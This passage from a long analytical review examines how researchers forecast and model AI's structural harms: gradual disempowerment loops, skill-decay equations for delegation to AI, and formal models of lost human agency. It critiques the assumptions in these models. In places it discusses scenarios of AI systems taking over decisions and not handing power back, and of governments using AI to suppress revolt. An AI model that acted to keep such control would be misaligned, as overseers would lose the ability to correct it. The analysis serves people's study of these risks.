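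These results deserve more trust than earlier claims of parity with human forecasters. Many of those claims came from testing models on past events, whose outcomes can appear in training data or misdated search results. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses up to May, rejected such claims as inconclusive for this reason. On live questions about the next few months, the best AI systems now seem about as good as the best people.

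The 297 questions in Metaculus's spring tournament all concerned events between January and May 2026, and they are not the questions that matter most for structural harms. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists several kinds of forecast that AI systems have not yet been shown to do well, including forecasts over decades and conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of what will happen if something else does. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested the AI systems of the time on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary ones.

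Choosing between remedies is harder still, because it requires a causal forecast. Suppose hospitals introduce compulsory unaided sessions only after their doctors' skills have slipped. A forecaster could correctly predict that hospitals with such sessions will have less skilled doctors, but a minister who mistook this for an effect of the sessions would abolish them. To test whether AI systems can distinguish causal forecasts from predictions like this one, researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Music Lab used the same method, but a Freeciv game can be replayed any number of times. The drawback is that the game's rules never change.

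Astral Codex Ten reports that leading forecasters, both human and artificial, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. Some experts see this as one large correlated mistake that won't necessarily recur. Either way, the hospital's equations use the AI's future performance as an input, so their forecasts can be no more accurate than the forecast of that performance.

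### Tests that would take a century

Most of these experiments produced an answer within months, and the longest forecast covered six years of a child's life, but a structural harm may take decades to develop. Coin tosses would get five yes-or-no forecasts right one time in 32, so five successes in a row are decent but not overwhelming evidence of skill. Five separate tests of twenty-year forecasts in a single country would take a century. Other countries provide more cases, but they buy the same AI systems and copy one another's policies, so these cases provide less evidence than independent ones would. For a harm like gradual disempowerment, people would first have to agree on how to measure the outcome.

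Nobody has made and checked enough long-range forecasts of structural harms to show whether such forecasts succeed or fail. Anyone who puts a confident date on one of these harms therefore has no track record to support it, and the success of AI systems at predicting next month's events doesn't provide one. Anyone who claims to have proved that forecasting is impossible also lacks the evidence. Salganik and colleagues say that the Fragile Families result concerns six outcomes in one group of people, and they expect predictability to vary elsewhere.

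Even in Music Lab, predictability varied from song to song. Luck largely determined which middling songs did well, but very good songs seldom flopped. Competition between several similar AI suppliers may resemble the contest among middling songs. The decline of a skill that nobody practises could be more predictable, like the success of a very good song, because the same cause pushes in the same direction every year. Researchers can test this without waiting a century by comparing radiology departments, since there are thousands of them and some will hand over their scans to AI years before others.

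## Causal maps of AI's structural harms

Nobody has a track record of predicting when structural harms will happen, but a causal map doesn't require one because it leaves out timing and size. Some researchers have drawn such maps for AI, and others have written prose arguments that are easy to turn into maps.

### Loops with no first cause

Kilian sorts structural risks by what comes first. In one category, a social condition leads to harm from AI, as when competition pushes a firm to release a model before testing it properly. In another, an AI system disturbs society, as social media algorithms may have done by making politics more polarised. The third category is harmful feedback loops. He admits that the sorting is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because each cause sets off others. A loop diagram avoids that problem because it can be drawn without deciding where a loop begins.

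The main drivers in Kilian's account are trust, power and incentives, and two of the loops he describes show how they interact. In one, about autonomous weapons, a state that distrusts its rival has an incentive to give machines more control over its weapons, which makes the rival more distrustful and gives it the same incentive. Every arrow in the loop is positive, so the loop is reinforcing. Kilian compares this to unrestricted submarine warfare, which he says all parties considered unthinkable before the First World War, until one side used it and the others followed.

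The other loop narrows the range of options. Organisations that delegate decisions to AI tend to get the option the system rates as best or most probable, and those decisions become inputs for the next round of recommendations. Kilian bases this partly on the claim that AI systems are deterministic while human choices are partly random. Chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness, but the loop doesn't depend on determinism. A thousand organisations that consult the same system will probably still make more similar choices than a thousand that consult their own staff.

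Arrows also make weak connections look strong. Kilian traces a line from the first coal-fired power stations and railways to the combustion engine and then to the transport of military equipment in the Second World War. Each step is plausible, but he concedes that direct links between technological progress and conflict are "tenuous". If each of five arrows passes on half the change it receives, the last variable changes by only about 3% as much as the first. The map would look the same if every arrow passed on the full change.

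Kilian proposes an index of warning signs to add some measurement, although he doubts that anyone can measure structural risk precisely. A single score could hide what the map is meant to show. For example, a country that depends heavily on AI but regulates it strictly might score the same as one with little dependence and no rules, even if dependence is falling in the first and rising in the second.

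Despite these doubts, he continues because he thinks mapping and simulation can help people prepare for the unexpected. As an example of what they might otherwise miss, he says nobody foresaw how content-selection algorithms would affect voting and teenage suicide until the algorithms reached a certain level of sophistication. But if so, a causal map drawn before then would have left those effects out.

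### How a loss of influence could spread

The argument for gradual disempowerment is also structured as a causal map. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from two reasons why societies broadly serve their members: people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the economy, the state and culture cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people.

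In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Firms pay people to work, people spend their wages, and firms make what people will buy. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and firms have less reason to make what people want. Expectations can speed this up. When people and firms expect AI to take over a task, they invest less in learning it, which makes AI more likely to take it over. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". It resembles the hospital's loop, except that it can start before anyone has delegated anything to AI.

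Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI profits to today's "rentier states", which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens. Automating police and military work would also remove people who might refuse an order.

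Culture depends on people because ideas have always spread through them. Ideas that ruin a community tend to disappear with it, but that limit weakens if AI systems create, select and pass on ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now take on the same role after a few lines of prompting.

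Each of these three systems influences the other two, which makes six arrows. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the systems would keep one another in check. First, the influence can be harmful as easily as helpful, as when the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes. Second, using one system to rescue another may leave the first more exposed. Third, the incentive to replace people with AI applies to all three, so there may be no healthy system left to correct the others.

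On a map of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, all six arrows are therefore roughly positive, so every loop is reinforcing. These loops amplify gains as well as losses, so if people won more say over the state, they would also gain more say over the economy. In the argument, human influence declines because of something outside the loops, the competitive pressure to replace people with AI. Whether disempowerment follows depends on how strong that pressure is and what counteracts it.

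### A loop drawn as a line

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) turns part of this argument into a flowchart. Chin rates six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, including intent, the number of agents involved and linearity, and then maps a path from hazard to harm for each. Chin rates gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, and associates non-linear risks with feedback loops and cascades. Yet the pathway Chin describes for it is a sequence in which AI becomes capable, people use it widely, it displaces workers from jobs they could live on, and those workers can no longer afford basic necessities.

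A sequence makes it easy to ask where someone could intervene. Chin reasons that intervening at the start is hard because capable AI is largely desirable, so most of the effort has to go into managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

Kulveit and colleagues identify a side effect of this kind of remedy. If a government distributes AI-generated wealth to citizens, they become more dependent on the government, which depends less on them because it no longer taxes their work. On the flowchart, redistribution solves the problem by breaking the last link. On a loop map, it has a minus arrow to poverty and a plus arrow to dependence on the state. Redistribution could still be the right policy, since destitute people also have little influence, but the flowchart leaves out its political downside. It also leaves out anticipatory disinvestment, which would need an arrow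 from expected job losses back to AI development.

Chin acknowledges that each pathway covers only one scenario and includes no probabilities. For non-linear risks in general, Chin recommends other methods, such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering technique for examining how the parts of a system control one another.

Chin cites the flash crash of 2010, which wiped out almost $1 trillion in market value, as a historical precedent for gradual loss of control. But the market fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, and a chain that runs from hazard to harm can't represent the rebound.

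### Forces that push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička focuses on recovery and resistance. He argues that gradual scenarios of AI catastrophe use feedback "exclusively" to reinforce risks and do not account for feedback that would slow them down. He mainly criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent system with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. In the paper's illustrative 2040 scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fake content has polluted public debate. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets collapse,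 riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Jedlička objects that both accounts treat people mostly as onlookers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have more recently gone on strike to demand rules on AI. He also expects outcomes to vary with local institutions. The European Union's labour protections, for example, may soften job losses that would cause more unrest elsewhere. And people react to what they believe AI is doing. If a firm lays off staff after bad business decisions but the public blames AI, the protests will target AI.

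"Exclusively" is too strong for either text. Kulveit and colleagues discuss several balancing forces and explain why they expect them to weaken. Citizens can revolt, but AI could help a government predict unrest and shut it down. Societies develop "cultural antibodies", such as wariness of spam and addictive feeds, but these take time, and AI may change culture faster than people learn. Countries can limit their use of AI, but those that do may lose power to those that don't. The Sydney example also includes a balancing response, since companies now usually adjust their public models to keep the character from appearing.

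Kasirzadeh's text also includes balancing feedback. She explains that the zigzags in her chart of accumulating risk represent possible local recoveries, and she refers to a threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain an escalation, which implies that it can until then. The conflicts she describes only make things worse. When citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and the riots after the blackout deepen the crisis.

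A fairer version of Jedlička's criticism is that both accounts mention balancing forces without showing that they would fail in time. Revolt is one example. The reply that AI will suppress it works only if governments automate their police and armies before mass unemployment brings people onto the streets. If jobs disappear first, governments would have to rely on human officers who may sympathise with the protesters. Kulveit and colleagues describe both kinds of automation but do not establish which would come first.

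Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed either. He grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to stop AI's spread. He also expects workers and firms whose income depends on AI to form a bloc that defends it, which would be another reinforcing loop. He aims to widen the range of plausible futures, including a "social singularity", a sudden break in social life caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, perhaps before the technology arrives.

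### Which loop is stronger

The hospital is small enough to test the claim that maps reveal feedback nobody had noticed. Suppose its managers know that the AI system saves time and that doctors are getting less practice, but treat these as separate matters. Drawing the arrow from skill back to delegation shows them that the decline could feed itself. One manager replies that the hospital would notice, because less skilled doctors make more mistakes, and mistakes lead to retraining. This adds a second loop to the map:

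Balancing: skill →(−) failures →(+) retraining →(+) skill

The AI's reliability can also be added to the map. Doctors delegate more to a more reliable system, so reliability has a plus arrow to delegation. It also has a minus arrow to failures, because weak skills mostly show when the AI is wrong or out of service. A more reliable system therefore speeds up the loss of skill while reducing the failures that would expose it and prompt retraining. The managers could easily have missed this, which is another reason to test doctors regularly instead of waiting for something to go wrong.

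But the managers can't tell from the map whether retraining will be enough. Suppose skill starts 10 points below its original level. Each year the reinforcing loop widens the gap by 20% of its current size, and retraining closes 30% of it. The gap then shrinks by 10% a year, to about 3.5 points after ten years. If we swap the two percentages, the gap grows to about 26 points. The map has the same variables, arrows and signs in both cases.

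Delay also matters. In the first case, retraining is the stronger force. But if failures take so long to surface that each year's retraining closes 30% of the gap as it was three years earlier, the gap grows to almost 18 points before it begins to fall. Equations can determine which loop dominates, but only for assumed strengths and delays.

The same uncertainty is much greater for a whole society. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that it is unclear how different kinds of feedback interact, and she calls for dynamic models checked against history and experiments. She also proposes monitoring for critical thresholds, but leaves locating them to other work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, which would track the pressure towards disempowerment. To find out whether this pressure is stronger than the resistance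 to it, researchers would also need to measure the resistance, for instance how often strikes, court rulings or elections change the way organisations use AI. Kulveit and colleagues include one such measure, the effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms.

Even the direction of the feedback can be uncertain. If the hospital's managers blame a missed tumour on lack of practice, they will order retraining, and the loop is balancing. If they blame the doctors' judgement, they may give the AI more scans, so that failures lead to more delegation, less skill and more failures. Jedlička's point about interpretation is strongest here, because what people believe about a failure determines which loop follows. Similarly, resistance to surveillance might make one government back down and another watch its citizens more closely.

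A modeller can draw both arrows, but the resulting map is compatible with almost any outcome. To narrow the range of outcomes, she would have to find out whether hospitals responded to earlier failures with more training or more automation.

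## Equations and simulations of AI's structural harms

Several teams have tried to supply the rates that causal maps of AI's harms leave out. The most detailed attempt is *The enrichment paradox*, in which Park and colleagues claim that human skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of full human capability. They also claim that people would keep most of their capability if they had to do a fifth of their tasks without AI.

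### Two equations for skill and delegation

Park and colleagues track human skill, H, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D. Both lie between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, α is the rate at which people learn from practice, and β is the rate at which they forget. γ sets how quickly they respond to a gap between the AI's capability and their own. The model is close to the hospital's, with two additions. People need some skill to gain more, so learning is proportional to H + ε, where ε is a small constant (0.01) that lets a complete beginner start. People also copy one another, so delegation grows faster when the population's average delegation, D̄, is high. δ is the strength of this social pressure.

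While K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep full skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no skill left. Which one a population reaches depends on where it starts. Once K reaches 1, only the second outcome is stable.

### One measurement for each skill

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate from earlier studies of four activities. Each study supplied one number, the share of skill that people had lost after a certain time with a tool. If skill fades exponentially, the forgetting rate is

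β = −ln(1 − loss) / time.

The formula gives a rate of 0.02 per week for the endoscopists who found 21% fewer growths after twelve weeks, 0.047 per session for pupils who used GPT-4, 0.01 per month for drivers who used satellite navigation and 0.002 per month for airline pilots who used autopilot.

A formula with one adjustable number can match any single measurement, so these matches do not test the equations. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, but they see value in the same equations working for four different activities. That isn't much of an achievement, because the formula would have returned a forgetting rate for any loss in any activity. A real test would be to measure the same people several times and check whether their skill followed the predicted curve.

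Some of the four numbers may not measure forgetting. The pupils were in a randomised trial in Turkish high schools. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) also describes this trial. Pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did about 48% better on practice problems, then scored 17% below a control group in an exam without AI. They may have learned less than the control group rather than forgotten more. Park and colleagues treat the pilots' 38% failure rate on basic tasks as a 38% loss of skill, although a small decline could have pushed many pilots just below the pass mark. They also convert the satellite navigation study's correlation between use and declining spatial memory into a loss of roughly 30%.

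The simulation also sets β at 0.03 per step, but a step has no stated length. In some runs, newcomers replace 2% of the population at each step, which would suit a step of about a year. A forgetting rate of 0.03 a year is close to the pilots' rate but more than thirty times slower than the endoscopists'. Without a fixed step length, nobody can say when the predicted collapse should happen.

### School scores and internet adoption

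Park and colleagues also fitted their model to 102 mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The learning rate, the forgetting rate and the factor that converts skill into PISA points are the same for every country. The fit looks excellent, with an R² of 0.946.

However, this fit uses the share of people who use the internet as its measure of delegation. The series ends before chatbots came into common use, so it contains almost no information about AI. Scores fell more steeply where more people were online, but schools also changed in other ways over those two decades. Park and colleagues accept that the fit does not establish a cause.

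The fit also leaves out the feedback loop in which falling skill leads to more delegation, because it uses only the skill equation and takes delegation from the internet data. That loop produces the collapse, so a good fit without it is no evidence that the collapse would happen.

Even the high R² is less impressive than it seems. Three shared numbers cannot produce a low starting score for Indonesia and a high one for Finland, so each country's starting level has to come from the data. Countries that did well in 2003 mostly still did well in 2022, so a model that predicted no change would probably also get a high R². Park and colleagues prefer their model to two simpler ones because it has a lower score (521, against 541 and 547) on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises every adjustable number. But they count the 15 starting levels as adjustable numbers in the exponential model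 and not in their own. Counting them in both would add about 69 to their model's score and make it the worst of the three.

The average score across the OECD fell by 5.6%, less than the model predicted. Park and colleagues call this "itself a validating prediction", arguing that tools like calculators are too limited to do much damage. If a larger fall would also have confirmed the model, the result is weak evidence for it.

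### Where the 0.85 comes from

The threshold of 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people whose decisions and skills vary at random. After 200 steps, their average skill is above 0.80 if K is below 0.80. The average is 0.59 when K is 0.85, 0.16 when K is 0.90 and 0.05 when K is 0.95.

This early collapse may not require the random fluctuations that Park and colleagues blame for it. The simulated people start with a skill of 0.8 and delegate 10% of their tasks. From that starting point, the two equations also lead to dependence when K is 0.85, using the simulation's basic rates and no randomness. (This calculation leaves out the simulation's occasional AI failures and a setting for the share of tasks that AI can do, which appears in neither equation.) The paper's supplement also describes a population that starts with a skill of 0.95 and delegates only 2% of its tasks. That population stays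 close to full skill for every K below 1. The threshold therefore depends on more than the AI. It moved between about 0.82 and 0.92 when Park and colleagues varied the rates, and a different starting point can move it further.

Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI model's score by an expert's score on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4, released in March 2023, averages 0.86, which is past the threshold. A lower estimate of its bar exam result brings the average down to 0.83. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, averages 0.96. On the medical test, GPT-4 already scored 1.00, the level at which dependence is the only outcome even in the equations without randomness. Doctors have not lost their skills wholesale since then, but this doesn't refute the model, because each of its steps could last a year. The medical score also doesn't show that AI matches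 doctors at work. Exam answers are easier to score than patient care, so Park and colleagues treat their values of K as upper bounds.

They write that current evidence supports the rates of decay but not the existence of a tipping point, which they describe as a hypothesis derived from the model.

### Failures, practice and recovery

The simulation's most surprising result is that unreliable AI can leave people more skilled. With K at 0.9, skill ends at 0.127 if the AI always works and at 0.346 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time. Park and colleagues call this antifragility. The direction of the effect follows from the equations, in which people learn only by doing tasks themselves. But the model leaves out the harm that failures do. If people delegate everything whenever the AI works, average performance is 0.90 with the reliable AI and about 0.76 with the unreliable one. A hospital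 could get the same practice with less harm by scheduling it and having a colleague check the results.

Mandatory practice prevents only part of the loss of skill. When people do 20% of their tasks without AI, their skill falls from 0.8 to 0.305 instead of to 0.159. Their final skill is 92% higher, which is the headline figure, but they still lose more than half of the skill they started with. To end above 0.5, which Park and colleagues use as a threshold for resilience, people have to do 40% of their tasks unaided.

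The paper's own equations contradict its most alarming claim, that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. In the equations, skill comes back faster than it faded once people practise again. If people stop using AI altogether, skill rises from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 78 steps at the basic learning rate, while the fall from 0.5 to 0.01 under full delegation takes 130 steps. The paper's analysis of recovery times gives almost the same figure for the rise, although its supplement elsewhere gives about 2,000.

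Dependence persists in the model because people with little skill have good reason to keep using a better machine. A rule that limits delegation could therefore reverse the loss of skill, but waiting for people to change their minds would not. In practice, recovery would also depend on whether anyone was left to teach. The model represents this with the constant ε, which Park and colleagues recommend keeping high through training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

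### How much delegation is too much

A simpler version of the model, which is not in the paper, shows what the tipping point depends on. Leave out social pressure and the small relearning term, so that δ and ε are both zero. Delegation then stops changing when people are exactly as good as the AI, at H = K. Skill stops changing when learning and forgetting cancel:

α(1 − H)(1 − D) = βD.

If r is the learning rate divided by the forgetting rate, the two conditions meet at

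D = r(1 − K) / (1 + r(1 − K)).

People who are as good as the AI but delegate more than this limit will gradually become dependent on it, and those who delegate less will return to full skill. With K at 0.85, the limit is 0.13 if people learn as fast as they forget (r = 1) and 0.43 if they learn five times as fast (r = 5). Two professions could therefore delegate very different shares of their work to the same AI before their skills were in danger. With a better AI (K = 0.95), the limit for r = 5 falls to 0.20.

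The school scores show roughly how uncertain r is. The best-fitting rates give an r of about 3.3 and a limit of 0.33. But varying the learning rate alone across its 95% confidence interval gives limits from 0.23 to 0.59, so a school that allowed AI for 40% of homework could be well inside the safe range or well outside it.

### If assisted work also teaches

More data could narrow the range for r, but they would not settle whether the equations have the right form. This structural uncertainty can matter more than uncertainty about any rate. Park and colleagues assume that people learn nothing from the tasks they delegate. But a doctor who compares the AI's report with the scan may learn something. Adding a single term, τD(1 − H), to the growth of skill would account for this, where τ is the rate at which people learn from assisted work.

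When people delegate everything, unaided practice stops, and skill settles where assisted learning balances forgetting:

τ(1 − H) = βH, so H = τ/(τ + β).

If assisted work teaches people as fast as they forget, they keep half of their skill, whereas in the original equations they keep none. Even if it teaches a quarter as fast, they keep a fifth. If τ were large enough to keep H above K, people who delegated everything would become better than the AI and take tasks back, so the trap would disappear. With K at 0.85, τ would have to be almost six times β, which seems unlikely for someone who merely approves the AI's answers.

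The Turkish trial shows why existing data can't settle this. Pupils who used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers did not score significantly below the control group. Park and colleagues interpret this as less delegation, but it could equally mean that assisted work taught the pupils something. Both explanations fit the exam results, but they imply very different futures for people who use such a tutor for everything. Several exams over a few years could distinguish between the two explanations.

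Park and colleagues tested one other change of structure, a version with two skills in which people spend the time they save on one skill practising the other. Average capability then rises slightly above its original level, until AI becomes good at both. They also found that the equations give a loss of capability 46% to 152% larger than the simulation does, although both represent the same mechanism.

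### A model in which people can gain

Jolakoski and colleagues built a model in which AI can either raise or lower human ability. They represent ability with two scores from intelligence research: fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what people have learned). Each supports the other, and without AI they settle at about 88 and 105 respectively on an IQ scale. They took the starting equations from research on ageing, but chose illustrative values instead of fitting the equations to data.

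AI can strengthen or weaken four links in this model: how well each ability sustains itself and how much each supports the other. Because the two abilities support each other, changing one link at a time makes both rise or both fall. Opposing changes are more interesting. Suppose AI strengthens the decay of reasoning by a proportion n, and also strengthens reasoning's contribution to knowledge by a proportion p. This might happen if a system did much of someone's thinking but helped her learn more from the thinking she still did. Then

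- both abilities fall if p is less than n;
- knowledge rises and reasoning falls if p is between n and 1.89n;
- both abilities rise if p is above 1.89n.

The AI's capability cancels out of these conditions, so more capable AI makes the changes larger but doesn't determine their direction. In the enrichment paradox, by contrast, better AI always favours dependence.

If AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge enough, the model has no stable positive level of human knowledge beyond a certain machine capability. If AI makes existing knowledge hinder new reasoning, knowledge and reasoning can rise and fall in a 31.5-year cycle. Fluid reasoning then varies between 9 and 43 on a scale where the average is 100, and a score of 9 is about six standard deviations below average. Jolakoski and colleagues present the cycle only as a structural possibility.

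They vary AI's effects by hand, so their model cannot predict which outcome to expect. They know of no record that follows people's abilities over several years of AI use. Even estimates of current AI's capability depend on the measure. Jolakoski and colleagues place a frontier model at about 54% of their human baseline across a broad set of abilities, while the four tests in the enrichment paradox put GPT-4.1 at 96%. If the lower figure is the right value for K, the predicted collapse is still some way off.

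### Counting who can decide

People could keep their skills and still lose influence over decisions. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model this loss in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

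Suppose a hospital committee of five doctors decides by majority. Any three doctors form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which people can lose agency:

- *Human disenfranchisement* takes people out of decisions. If the hospital automates two doctors' seats away, any two of the remaining three can decide.
- *AI enfranchisement* gives machines a say. If two AI systems join the five doctors as voting members, a majority needs four votes. Of the 35 possible groups of four, only five consist entirely of doctors.
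- *Agenda control* lets AI shape the options that people see, even if it has no vote.

The proposed measures are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and their membership. These work well for a committee with written rules, but agenda control is harder to measure. If an AI system shortlists three scanners out of twenty, any three doctors can still choose among those three, so counting votes would reveal no change. An auditor would have to know about the other seventeen scanners. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says that people would not even know about the options an AI had excluded.

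He also suggests simpler warning signs, such as how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the system handles. These are easier to collect but can be misleading. For example, overrides become rarer when people stop thinking for themselves, but also when the AI makes fewer mistakes.

The mathematics describes a possible end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. It does not establish that institutions are moving towards that state, or that the coalition would consist of machines. In a committee that requires unanimity, the only minimal decisive coalition is the whole committee. Who belongs to the coalition therefore matters more than how many such coalitions there are.

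The claim of irreversibility needs separate support. In the interview, Boudreaux argues that AI systems in control might not hand power back, that people might no longer have the skills to take over, and that removing the systems would be costly. These causal claims are plausible, but counting coalitions doesn't test them. Moon and Boudreaux's report recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which could provide a test. For example, a hospital could run a department without AI for a week.

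### Results that follow from the assumptions

Other models reach dramatic conclusions with much less work. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments will neglect slow problems for visible crises, delegate more to AI and lose the capacity to judge its advice. In his model, next year's capacity equals this year's multiplied by

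1 − (loss from delegation) − (loss from disuse).

Neither loss can be negative, so capacity can never rise. Sahoo concludes that the decline becomes irreversible after about 18 years, or 25 with the usual safeguards. Those dates depend on the chosen rates, but the equation rules out recovery whatever the rates are. He also reports that capacity recovers under a full set of reforms, which this equation cannot produce. The evidence for the rates is also weak. For example, one source for the yearly loss from disuse is the psychology paper *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*.

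Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, describe a loop in which people who rely on AI think less and produce poorer data, from which developers then train poorer models. They claim that the system flips from growth to degeneration at a critical level of reliance. Their equation for human cognition is

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r,

where u is reliance on AI, which they treat as fixed, and r is outside help such as education. Neither the quality of data nor the capability of AI appears in it, so the loop never closes. Cognition settles at (a(1 − u) + r)/(bu), which falls smoothly as u rises. The other two equations, in the form that Wu and colleagues simulate, are also linear, and the whole system has one equilibrium that is stable for every u above zero. There is no critical level at which it could flip. They do say that the model is conceptual and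 that nobody has validated it quantitatively.

*Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Astobiza, 2025), an agent-based study in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, simulated four types of artificial agent: cooperators, defectors, super-reciprocators and free riders. Cooperation lasted only when resources were plentiful, and crowded populations split into competing groups. In a post about the study, *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, Astobiza says the pattern suggests that human agency shrinks as artificial agents become better at aligning with one another. But the four types include no humans, so the simulation cannot show people losing agency. Astobiza makes that connection by analogy with cases such as automated hiring.

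### What survives a change of assumptions

Biologists have long had to choose between models that are all unrealistic in some way. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins proposed trusting a result if several models with different assumptions lead to it. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The philosopher William Wimsatt later developed this idea, known as robustness analysis, and warned that agreement can be misleading when the models are not really independent.

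A total loss of skill fails this test because it no longer occurs if people learn anything from assisted work, and Jolakoski and colleagues find conditions under which both abilities rise. The threshold of 0.85 also fails, since it depends on the population's starting point, the rates and the tests used to measure AI.

The existence of a tipping point holds up better. The hospital's equations also have one, even though people in that model can learn without any existing skill. With K at 0.85, the limit on delegation is 0.15 for r = 1 and 0.47 for r = 5, close to the 0.13 and 0.43 in the simplified enrichment model. But the two pairs of equations are closely related to each other and to those of Huang and Vishnoi, so their agreement adds little evidence for a tipping point.

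A model that MIT describes is more independent, because it relies on incentives rather than forgetting. In it, people who get accurate answers from AI put less effort into learning, and because that effort also builds the community's shared knowledge, the shared knowledge shrinks. Modestly accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off, and the process can have a tipping point. The model makes it more credible that a decline can reinforce itself when people respond to better AI by learning less, but it gives no reason to expect the same threshold in different professions.

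The benefit of unaided practice is also fairly robust. It holds in the enrichment model, even if people also learn from assisted work. Under full delegation, skill settles where that learning exactly offsets forgetting, so any unaided practice raises skill further. All these versions assume that practice builds skill, which has far more evidence behind it than any of the thresholds. How much practice people need is much less certain.

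None of these models revealed a new feedback loop. People had already described the loop between delegation and skill in words, and the modellers put it in by hand. But the calculations did show consequences that are hard to see from the words alone, such as the conditions under which damage to reasoning still leaves people better off, and the finding that skill in the enrichment model returns faster than it fades. This last finding contradicts the conclusion drawn from the same equations in the model's own paper.

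The weakest assumption in the skill models is still that low skill leads to more delegation. Park and colleagues cite findings that less experienced programmers accept more of an AI assistant's suggestions, and that 42% of non-expert physicians accepted incorrect AI diagnoses. Both findings concern people who had less expertise to begin with. To show that the feedback loop exists, researchers would have to follow the same people and see whether they delegate more as their skill fades.

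## Case studies of models used to justify decisions

Park and colleagues call their tipping point a hypothesis, but a minister who already wants to restrict AI in hospitals could quote their figure of 0.85 as if it were a measurement. This would be legitimation, the use of a model's authority to justify a decision or belief that the model does not support. People can do this with an accurate model too, by claiming more for it than it shows.

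### Why officials like numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that public officials came to rely so heavily on quantification because outsiders distrusted them. An agency without secure authority can't simply state its experts' judgement, so it needs a procedure that seems to leave no room for favouritism. Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, adopted stricter cost-benefit rules as rival agencies and powerful opponents challenged its dams.

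Requiring every dam to pass the same test does limit favouritism, but it becomes a problem when someone settles a disputed question inside the calculation. Suppose a health ministry's model counts doctors' salaries and missed tumours, but not the ability to cope when the AI system is down. The model will favour delegating work to the AI, and most people will see only that result. A radiologist who has worked through an outage could explain what is missing, but not if she can't read the equations or doesn't know that someone chose to leave it out.

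In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (2020), Andrea Saltelli and colleagues ask modellers to publish their assumptions, test how far the results depend on them, and disclose whose interests shaped the question. In *Escape from Model Land* (2022), the statistician Erica Thompson calls the place where all of a model's assumptions are true "model land". "Skill collapses at 0.85" is true in model land. To apply it to hospitals, someone has to compare the model with data or judge how hospitals differ from it, and Thompson wants modellers to make that judgement openly. Neither work recommends giving up models.

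### The Limits to Growth

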